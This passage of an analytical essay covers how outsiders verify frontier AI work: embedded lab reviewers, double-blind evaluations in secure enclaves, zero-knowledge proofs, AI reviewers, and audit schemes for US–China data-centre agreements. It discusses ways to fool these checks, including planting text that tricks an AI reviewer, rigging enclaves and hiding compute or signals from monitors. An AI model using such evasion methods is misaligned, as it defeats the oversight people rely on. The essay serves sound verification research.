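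Anthropic compares its arrangement to the practice of placing examiners permanently in large banks. That comparison sets a high standard, because American banks can't choose their examiners or send them away, even though the banks' fees fund much of the supervision. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would be overwhelmed by the volume of internal material. He is right that they can't audit everything, but as with reasoning traces, they could still learn a lot from a random sample they draw themselves.

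Paying reviewers from a common fund and having a public body assign them would solve most of the problem of capture. But this would take longer to set up, and few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. For the next year or two, the practical choice is probably between reviewers that the companies pick and no reviewers.

### When the company changes its mind

The companies admitted these reviewers voluntarily and could remove them. A company can also make access less useful without ending it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the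 dismissals could have damaged the reviews as much as a formal restriction would, because staff often know which documents a reviewer should ask for.

METR has proposed several safeguards, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Each makes it easier to see when a company stops cooperating. If reviewers may announce that their access has ended and what they were investigating at the time, the company has a reason not to end it. This works only if the company cares about its reputation at that moment, which is a poor assumption for one that believes it is about to win a race. A legal duty like the one in Illinois would be more reliable.

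### Reviewers as a way in

Reviewers can leak secrets just as government testers can. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents were minor, but a small nonprofit that works with several frontier developers is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

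The companies seem more worried that evaluators will carry what they learn to a competitor. Reviewers can't be made to forget a training method, and a reviewer who works at both Anthropic and OpenAI could pass ideas between them without meaning to. Separate teams for each company and a waiting period before a reviewer joins a rival would reduce this risk.

Having reviewers work on the company's premises and devices protects well against theft by outsiders, because the evidence never reaches the reviewers' own computers. But the company can record what reviewers open on its laptops and learn which lines of inquiry they are following, and it could then prepare its answers. Reviewers can limit this by requesting large batches of records without revealing which ones interest them, much as inspectors at an enrichment plant pick cylinders at random.

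### Reviewers that other governments don't trust

METR, Redwood and the companies they examine are all American. Washington can legally compel them in ways no foreign government can check, and in June it showed it was willing to cut foreigners off from a model overnight. A Chinese official therefore has little reason to believe an American nonprofit when it reports that it found no secret military project at an American laboratory, and an American official would have the same doubts about a Chinese reviewer.

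Allies can solve this more easily by sending their own people. Britain's AI Security Institute could place staff in a joint team, or confirm that METR had seen what it said it had. Rivals face the tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe, because OpenAI and the American government would regard the only reviewer Beijing would fully trust as a spy. Both sides might accept a team from neutral countries for a narrow question, but it would need years of shared work before either side relied on it for an important one. Technical methods that hide the secrets from the reviewers might make such a team easier to admit.

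Foreign governments can already get some use from the reviews by giving more weight to the criticism than to the praise. When METR and Redwood report that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps, even a suspicious reader in Beijing can believe it, because neither the company nor its government gains from the finding. The reviewers' assurance that a model is safe is harder to believe, because the company or its government could benefit from it.

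## Testing a model when neither side shows its secrets

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. If a developer sees the questions on a safety test in advance, it can train its model to answer them well. This can also happen by accident if the questions end up in the next batch of training data. Some questions are themselves dangerous, since a good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may have to contain correct facts about nuclear weapons. So the evaluator wants to keep the test secret and the developer wants to keep the weights secret, but running the test requires bringing the two together somewhere.

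The evaluator usually reveals its questions to the developer by sending them to a model on the developer's computers. It relies on a contract, or on the developer's promise not to keep records. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test secret.

### The nuclear-risk classifier

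Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, worked around the problem without special hardware. The NNSA knows which questions about nuclear technology should cause alarm, but much of that knowledge is classified, and Anthropic has to protect the privacy of its users' conversations. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear-related conversations into concerning and harmless ones.

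After a year of trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment, NNSA staff wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic's team to see it, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. Anthropic then tested the classifier on artificial prompts it had generated from NNSA examples, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the test.

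Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 per cent correctly overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flagged none of those could still wrongly flag almost 4 per cent of harmless prompts in a much larger sample.

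Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in real use, where hardly anyone is trying to build a bomb. If 100 out of a million conversations are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

The classifier did raise false alarms after Anthropic began running it on what Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) calls a limited amount of Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second program, which looks at several flagged conversations together, classed these conversations as harmless. Encouragingly, the classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic.

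This arrangement worked because the NNSA could turn its secrets into a less secret list. Any warning sign too sensitive to share would be missing from the list and probably from the test prompts, so the 94.8 per cent doesn't show whether the classifier would catch it. To find such gaps, the NNSA would have to run classified questions through the classifier somewhere Anthropic couldn't read them.

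### A test inside a sealed chip

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs agreed code on data the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. That key disappears when the enclave stops.

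The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes to produce a record called an attestation. On its own, an attestation proves only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, outsiders need its source code and a build process that always produces an identical file. They can then build the program themselves and compare the hashes.

A test that hides both sides' secrets would go roughly as follows.

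1. One side starts an enclave, perhaps on a rented cloud computer. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can answer with an old recording.
3. Each side writes its code using a dummy version of the other's model or test.
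4. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients, erases everything and shuts down.

The fifth step is awkward because the code may be secret too. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Those functions perform operations such as multiplying arrays of numbers, and none can send data over a network. But hidden code can still influence the result that leaves the enclave.

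### How much an answer can reveal

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, and it reveals less if the person asking could have guessed it. Ten well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from 1,024, because each answer halves the number that remain. If an evaluator may choose 1,000 such questions, the answers can reveal up to 1,000 bits.

A leak of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, or about two lines of ordinary text. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits, so nobody could copy it this way in any reasonable time. But 1,000 bits is enough to reveal a password, an encryption key or the size of a training run. If the tester's secrets leak to the model's owner, it is also enough to reveal the full answer key to a true-or-false test with 1,000 questions.

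How much a test reveals therefore depends on what the enclave reports and how many times the evaluator can run the test. A total score on a test of 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values and reveals at most about 10 bits. A list of which questions the model passed can reveal up to 1,000 bits. The model's full replies reveal far more, and someone trying to copy the model could use them for distillation. If the evaluator can repeat the test with one question removed, it can subtract one score from the other and learn how the model did on that question. The safest arrangement is to fix the questions and the scoring before the test, release one total and allow very few repeats.

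### What the pilots did

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software called PySyft for this kind of shared computation, tried the idea with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2024. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, and five rows from a biology data set called CAMEL-bio. The enclave ran on an H100, a leading Nvidia AI chip of the time, in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

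Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge University measured the cost of the computing more carefully in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, in an Amazon enclave that worked only with ordinary processors (CPUs), which are much slower than the graphics chips (GPUs) that models normally run on. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into the enclave's memory. The table compares this setup with the same compressed model on four CPU cores without an enclave, and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

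| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test (%) | 51.4 | 52.6 | 58.9 |

Running the test in the enclave was about 110 times slower than running it on the GPU and cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times as their headline cost, but their table lists that as the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from using CPUs, since the enclave made the processor only about 10 per cent slower. The enclave roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine.

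GPU enclaves should slow computation much less. OpenMined and its partners cite Nvidia's figure of a less than 5 per cent slowdown on the H100, but neither of their pilots measured it. If the figure is even roughly right, slowdown is no longer a good reason to refuse this kind of test on a small model.

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, which had proposed the scale of audit levels, used questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The questions covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on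 harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies.

The pilot showed that a large company's lawyers and security staff would agree to such a test, which had been far from certain. But the pilot was an easy case in some ways. Flash Lite was the cheapest model in a family that was more than a year old, and it fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. An enclave spread over many chips can also leak information through the timing of messages between the chips, a problem engineers still have to solve.

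AVERI staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them by hand, so they saw more than a score. This was a limited risk for Google, because any customer can collect replies from the same model. But replies from a restricted model such as Mythos could themselves be dangerous.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than "double-blind" suggests. AVERI could not inspect some of the code in the enclave, and the approved list did not cover that code, because rewriting all of Gemini's software with open components would have taken too much work. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't reproduce the exact file that was running. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Google told AVERI beforehand that some code could not be inspected, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

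The pilot therefore protected the questions well against accidents, such as a log file ending up in training data, but much less well against deliberate cheating by Google. Accidents are probably the greater danger for most benchmarks, and the enclave was a real improvement over relying on a promise. NIST, the American standards agency, also plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

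A good score is little use to customers if the developer tests one model and sells another. Schnabl and colleagues designed a way for customers to confirm that a reply came from the tested model without seeing the weights or the test. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record in a public log. The record contains the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The service that customers use also runs in an enclave. It accepts a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log, and it then signs every reply.

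The developer has to run its whole service in enclaves for this to work, which is a much bigger commitment than a single test. Schnabl and colleagues also allow a developer to test a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model came from the full one. That record doesn't show that the two behave alike. In their experiment, the full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge. A test of the compressed model could likewise understate the full model's dangerous abilities.

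### Proofs that need no sealed chip

A cryptographic proof removes the chip's manufacturer from the list of parties to trust. The developer first publishes a hash commitment to its weights. With each answer, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof of one statement:

there are weights w such that hash(w) = c, and the model with weights w, given the question x, produces the answer y.

The evaluator knows c, x and y. It can check the proof on its own computer without learning anything else about w. The developer can't secretly use a safer model for the difficult questions, because that model's weights wouldn't match c.

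The proof doesn't show that any customer uses the committed model. It also doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, or the filters and tools that surround it in the finished product. This kind of proof doesn't hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to know x to run the model and construct the proof. Methods that calculate on encrypted data can hide the questions as well, but they add a lot more computation.

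The developer could show that the proofs apply to its product by attaching a commitment to every customer reply and later proving a random selection of the replies. As with random samples of reasoning traces, a few hundred proofs would probably be enough to expose a developer that used a different model for 1 per cent of its replies.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computing time they take. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A later system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights in its standard version. At 15 minutes per question, proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take 250 hours on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the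 number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 19 hours per question.

That is only a rough guide, because many machines could share the work, the methods are improving, and large models often use only some of their weights for each token. At present, though, proofs are practical for small models and spot checks but much too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

### Checks that depend on an expert

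A model's weights and the question determine its answer, so a computer can prove that the answer is genuine. But it takes an expert or an experiment to settle whether the answer would really help someone make a weapon. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that checks which depend on such an outside source cannot, in general, be zero-knowledge, even if the verifier has much more time than the original calculation took.

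The argument uses a large table of random bits with, say, 20 columns and about a million rows, each row with its own label. The prover claims to know the label of a row that contains only zeros. An outside source will reveal any entry in the table, but only to someone who supplies the row's label. If the verifier could be confident in the claim without looking up that row, a cheat could pick any row, pretend that it held only zeros and send exactly the messages that an honest prover would have sent. The verifier can catch the cheat only by looking up the row, which requires the secret label.

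Chiesa and colleagues compare this to a company that has designed a promising drug. A possible partner wants a laboratory to confirm that the drug works, but the laboratory needs a sample, and anyone with a sample can work out the structure. The result also rules out zero knowledge in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

If the outside source signs its answers, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim. In the nuclear case, an NNSA expert could read a model's replies and sign a rating for each. Anthropic could then prove to another government that every reply in the test had been rated harmless, without revealing any of the replies. The signatures usefully reduce the number of people who must see the secret, but the expert would still see everything, and the other government would have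 to trust the expert's judgement.

### Erasing the reviewer

An AI model might take the expert's place. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a capable model could act as the go-between for parties who won't show each other their data, as long as it keeps no memory and the parties control its inputs and outputs. To apply this to AI safety, the two sides would choose a reviewer model that both can examine and agree on a question, such as whether a set of training records shows an attempt to give a model hacking skills. They would load the reviewer into an enclave with the secret records. The reviewer would answer yes or no, and the enclave would then erase both the reviewer and the records.

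An AI reviewer is attractive because it forgets what it reviews, which METR's staff can't do. It could also read millions of pages and handle questions too vague for an ordinary program.

The reviewer's judgement is the weak point. An operator with a copy of the reviewer could keep rewriting its own records until the copy approved them, much as a warhead's owner who knows an information barrier's threshold knows which fakes will pass. The operator could also plant text in the records that tricks the reviewer into approving them. Keeping the reviewer's exact instructions secret from the operator would make it harder to test records in advance. But the operator would then have reason to fear that the instructions told the reviewer to leak information in its answer, although restricting the answer to one bit would limit the leak to one bit.

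A no from the AI reviewer would also cause trouble, because nobody could ask it why. An accused operator would say the reviewer had made a mistake, and the evidence would be gone. The two sides could agree in advance that a no leads to an inspection by people. The reviewer would then be used to decide where human inspectors need to look, which seems more realistic than having it deliver final verdicts.

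### Who holds the machine

Enclaves, and AI reviewers inside them, depend on the chip's protections holding. Academic researchers with physical access to servers have repeatedly broken enclaves on chips from the main manufacturers, sometimes with inexpensive equipment. Some read protected data, and others obtained the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker fake a report that the agreed software was running. Trask and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that a cloud company could physically inspect the memory and still not recover the data. Manufacturers can fix many weaknesses with software updates, and a verifier can refuse a chip that hasn't had them. But manufacturers mostly consider attacks by someone who can open the machine to be outside what an enclave is meant to stop.

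So it matters who hosts the enclave. If the evaluator hosts it, a successful attack could give the evaluator the weights. If the developer hosts it, the weights stay in its building, and an attack would expose the questions, which the evaluator can replace. The developer's premises are therefore better for secrecy. But a developer that can forge attestations can also forge the score without the evaluator being able to tell.

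This risk is usually tolerable between companies. Both sides can rent machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the result and would lose customers if its staff were caught opening servers. Contracts and the threat of lawsuits are further deterrents. An evaluator can also keep its most sensitive questions out of the enclave.

This risk is much more serious between rival states. The host's intelligence service could work on the machine for months, and no court would punish it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese official would also have to believe that the US government had never obtained their keys. An American official would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

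Running the test on both countries' chips helps each side trust the result, but it doesn't help protect the secrets. Schnabl and colleagues point out that if several kinds of enclave run the same test, each party can rely on the result from the one it trusts. But every enclave receives the secrets, so an attacker needs to break only one. Two rival states could reasonably use this setup for a test in which a leak would be embarrassing but not disastrous. Before putting frontier weights into such a machine, they would have to guard it together, with locks and cameras that both sides had checked.

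## Checking data centres under a US–China agreement

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to cover data centres with tens of thousands of chips each, far more than the single machine that two rival states might manage to guard together. Most of the chips would be doing ordinary commercial work. Inspectors would want to know what the chips were computing, but the owners would have commercial and military reasons not to show them.

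Suppose the two governments agree that anyone planning a training run above a set amount of computation must declare it in advance and let the other side monitor it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a rule like this to test ideas about verification. The rule gives each government warning of what the other is building, which makes a nasty surprise less likely, but it doesn't cap the size of runs or the abilities of models. Daley thinks this could suit both sides if neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that was ahead and did expect a monopoly would have little reason to declare its runs.

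The threshold might be 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used that figure for its reporting requirement. A hundred thousand H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about a month to reach it. A training run that large uses a lot of power and equipment, and inspectors have weeks to notice it before the model is ready.

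Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared training run matched the operator's description, and that any test results for the finished model were genuine. They would also have to confirm that nobody was carrying out an undeclared run, either on spare chips in a known data centre or at an undisclosed site.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for these jobs, three using hardware and three relying on people. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who got past one could still be caught by another. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would not affect universities and small companies.

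| Layer | What it could detect | What it could expose | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration, from records the chip keeps of its own activity | Potentially everything the chip does, if the features contain a hidden flaw | Openly vetted designs, a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and manufacturers willing to adopt them |
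| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | Weights, training data and code, if the tap or the computer analysing its data leaks | Suitable taps, software that matches traffic to a declared job, and small computer clusters that both sides can guard |
| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared, when inspectors also re-run part of the declared work | The timing and size of jobs, plus code and data during the re-runs | Tamper-proof enclosures, better predictions of power use, and tests for work designed to fool a re-run |
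| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations that employees know about | Whatever an employee decides to tell | Safe channels and protection from the employee's own government |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Employees' knowledge, and their identities, which a foreign spy service could use | Rules on whom inspectors may question and about what |
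| National intelligence | Hidden sites, chip purchases and private communications | Anything an agency can get, since the operator controls none of it | Little that is new, though agencies find it hard to show their evidence to others |

The features inside chips would give the clearest view of what each chip was doing. They would also require the most from China, which has long depended on American chip designs for much of its best computing. A feature that lets a chip report on its work may also let someone switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown, but a Chinese operator would still have to trust that nobody could switch off the chip without that approval. Operators might also have to replace the chips they already own.

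Taps and sensors have the advantage that engineers could add them to existing data centres. Sensors are less intrusive than taps, but they measure only the side effects of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) estimate how much hidden work power readings could fail to rule out on one type of chip. Their estimate is up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity if the only other check is on the precision of the declared arithmetic, and 0.059 times with the most additional access and restrictions.

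Governments could start almost immediately on the three layers that rely on people. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to the SEC, the American financial regulator, as a model for whistleblower payments. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Somebody inside a secret state project would probably care more about getting out safely than about money, and Scher suggests extending offers of asylum to the informant's family. This would be a lot to ask of either government, because each would be promising to tolerate its own citizens reporting on state secrets to a rival.

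Whistleblowers and interviews are much more likely to expose a violation if many people know about it. If each of 500 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a year, the chance of at least one report is over 99 per cent. With 50 people it is 39 per cent, and a government would presumably pick the 50 most loyal. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years. A secret project would then need fewer people, so whistleblowers and interviews might become less useful just as the agreement became more important.

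Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get round the hardware layers until researchers have built working versions and tested them against attacks.

### A data centre with a glass boundary

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines network taps with random audits, and describes where each cable would run in more detail than the other proposals. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, presents the design as a working draft for experts to criticise. Nobody has built the whole system. By August 2026 it was called "Glass Perimeter", because the two sides' electronics connect only through glass fibre and light.

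The key component is an optical splitter, a piece of fibre that divides light between two or more paths. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some light crosses from one to the other. A splitter contains no circuits, so it can't run a hidden program, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

Suppose that a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The system would handle it as follows.

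1. The question travels along a fibre into a closed group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer comes back along the same link. A splitter sends a copy of all this traffic to a small device belonging to the verifier.
2. The device hashes the traffic in blocks, without trying to work out what the blocks contain.
3. The hashes leave the building along a fibre with another splitter in it, so both sides receive them. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the device is sending nothing else.
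4. The operator stores the original traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it. It also keeps a list, called a manifest, of what each series of hashes represents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. It sends its choice into a sealed room inside the data centre, along a link that carries light in only one direction.
6. The operator brings the matching traffic into the room, together with the model's weights and whatever else the auditors need to repeat the calculation.
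7. At least three separate sets of computers do the audit. One belongs to the operator, one to the verifier and one to a third party. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, repeats the calculation, and checks whether the work was within the rules.
8. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a signed verdict leaves the room and both sides get a copy. Nothing else leaves.

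These hashes, like those Anthropic published for its unpatched software flaws, stop anyone from swapping a record later. The operator has to keep all its records in order because it doesn't know which ones the verifier will choose.

An operator fails the audit outright if it can't produce data matching a hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the two sides have to find out why, because the cause might be a false declaration or a faulty machine. If the sets of computers give different results from one another, no verdict leaves the room and the discrepancy needs investigating.

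The design doesn't specify what such an investigation would involve. This is a serious gap, because the agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every glitch as cheating, but a cheat who can blame glitches has less to fear from an audit. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends by establishing whether the cause was error or malice.

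Checks would often go wrong unless the calculations were exactly repeatable. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends partly on how many requests the chips are handling at once. The operator would therefore have to record the size of each batch of requests, the type of chip, the software versions and how it had divided the model among the chips. Cankaya has shown that software can reproduce one small open model's calculations exactly from this kind of record.

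### No chip that both sides must trust

The secure enclaves in the last section work only if everyone trusts the chip. Cankaya recommends that researchers give up on getting rival states to trust the same chip. Engineers have made a chip misbehave without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and in his account they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

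In the Glass Perimeter, each government needs to trust only its own computers. The two sides jointly inspect the splitters, the one-way links and the walls. They can also remove any optical part without warning and send it to a laboratory.

A dishonest verifier might build a device to steal the data it reads. The device receives every question and answer, but it can send data out only through a fibre that the operator monitors. It could try to hide a message in tiny variations in the brightness or timing of the light. To prevent this, the operator's own equipment would convert the light into an electrical signal and send it out again as new light at times the operator chooses. Because this equipment could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

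To cheat, an operator would have to make the verifier's device produce false hashes that still matched the data during a later audit. If the operator simply disabled the device, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

The greatest danger is in the sealed room, where the verifier's own computers handle the operator's weights. Protecting the weights depends on controlling what information leaves the room. Even a verdict can leak a little, because the verifier's computers could be programmed to disagree with the others. Cankaya counts each deliberate disagreement as a leak of one bit, which is a slight underestimate. If the computers can choose which of 10,000 audits to spoil, a single spoiled audit can convey about 13 bits, because its position carries information. This is still very little, but it is a good reason to set a strict limit on unexplained faults.

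The verifier also needs fast chips to repeat the calculations, and those chips are too complicated for anyone to vet fully. A small, simple computer would control them, giving them the inputs but withholding the answer the operator had claimed. A chip that someone had secretly rigged to approve everything then couldn't simply copy that answer.

All this shifts much of the work of checking from chips to buildings. The buildings would need guards and cameras to monitor who entered, and sensors to detect radio signals and other ways around the fibres. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could realistically keep such leaks below thousands of bits per second, though not at zero. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a newly trained model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but the same leak could carry nearly two million words of text a day. These defences would therefore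 be much more reliable at stopping an operator from removing a secretly trained model than at stopping the operator from using it inside the data centre.

The room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because even a few bits leaking to the verifier could matter. It might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to protect. But an agreement covering dozens of data centres would need dozens of such rooms, each holding the verifier's computers and, during audits, the operator's weights. Sharing a few rooms among many sites would leave fewer to guard, but operators would have to move their secrets between buildings. If zero-knowledge proofs become fast enough, they could replace the rooms.

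### Why training is harder to audit

The design above suits inference much better than training, which is what the rule covers. A few hundred chips can hold a whole model and answer questions on their own. The data crossing the boundary is mostly text, and a thousand-word answer takes up only about 6,000 bytes. An auditor can recompute a single answer on a small machine.

In a large training run, all the chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their corrections to its weights. Each round has one correction per weight, so for a model with a trillion weights, a round at two bytes per correction comes to two trillion bytes. A run has many thousands of rounds. Cankaya sees two ways of dealing with this much traffic. The verifier could draw the boundary around the entire training cluster, or tap the internal network and look at random samples of the traffic. Engineers are still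 investigating whether simple splitters work at the speeds of those internal links.

A boundary around the whole cluster keeps the traffic manageable but leaves long periods with little to audit. The operator loads the training data, and some time later the cluster produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. To confirm that the declared training led from one checkpoint to the next, an auditor has to repeat all the training in between. If 100,000 chips worked for a day between checkpoints, an auditor with 1,000 similar chips would need 100 days. The operator could save checkpoints more often so that each audit covered less work, but every checkpoint of a very large model takes up several terabytes.

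Some newer training methods let separate groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange results only occasionally, so an auditor could repeat one group's work to check it. But these methods also make it easier to spread a secret training run over several smaller sites.

Audits of inference are still useful under a rule about training, because they can show that chips said to be serving customers really are. Auditors would compare the number of answers a group of chips produced with the number it could have produced, and ask about any large shortfall. They could also fill the group's memory with random data and demand pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the right data comes back quickly enough, the memory had no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, and the chips couldn't do their normal work during that time. Experiments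 on this are at an early stage.

### What 300 clean audits can rule out

The verifier can't repeat every calculation in a data centre, but it doesn't need to. Suppose that a fraction p of the records breaks the rules and that the verifier audits n records chosen at random. As with random visits to an enrichment plant, the chance that all of them turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest violating share that is still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with finding nothing:

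p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. The last column of the table gives the chance of catching an operator that breaks the rules in one of every thousand records.

| Random audits, all clean | Largest violating share not ruled out | Chance of catching a 0.1% violator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

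Three hundred audits give the same assurance whether a data centre has a million records or a trillion, which is why Cankaya can hope to keep the system's cost below a tenth, and ideally a hundredth, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. A verifier that did 300 audits a day would reach 3,000 in ten days, so an operator that cheated steadily at a low rate would probably be caught before long.

But even a small share of a large data centre's computing can be significant. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would perform 10²⁷ operations in just under ten months. One per cent of that is 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the agreement's limit and the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An operator with ten such data centres could in principle hide 10²⁶ operations, enough for a training run at the limit, while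 staying within 1 per cent at each. With 10,000 clean audits at each site, the hidden total across all ten would be at most about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Even this assumes that 1 per cent of the records represents 1 per cent of the computing, which it may not. A training job can keep a chip busy for hours and send almost nothing across the boundary, while a customer's question uses the chip for a moment and creates a record at once. If the verifier picks blocks of traffic at random, it will mostly pick customers' questions. It would do better to pick random chips at random moments and require the operator to account for what each chip was doing.

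The formula also assumes that an audit never misses a violation. If auditors recognise only half of the violations they examine, the bound doubles, and they need 600 audits to rule out a violation rate of 1 per cent. This matters little when they are checking whether a calculation was training or inference, but more when they must judge the purpose of a conversation, as under a rule against helping with cyberattacks. A random sample also usually misses rare events, as with reasoning traces. If an operator breaks such a rule once in a million records, 300 audits have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding a violation.

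Audits can only check traffic that the verifier can sample. More audits would not reveal signals that bypass the fibres, chips outside the monitored groups or data centres that the operator never declared. Inspectors would need to find those by counting chips or using intelligence and informants.

A rule about large runs would also miss some important work that uses less computing power. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments needing less computing power than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for training tenfold, a permitted run just below 10²⁶ operations could produce what used to take almost 10²⁷. More computing time for each answer can also improve a model's abilities after training. The two governments would therefore have to keep renegotiating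 the limit.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

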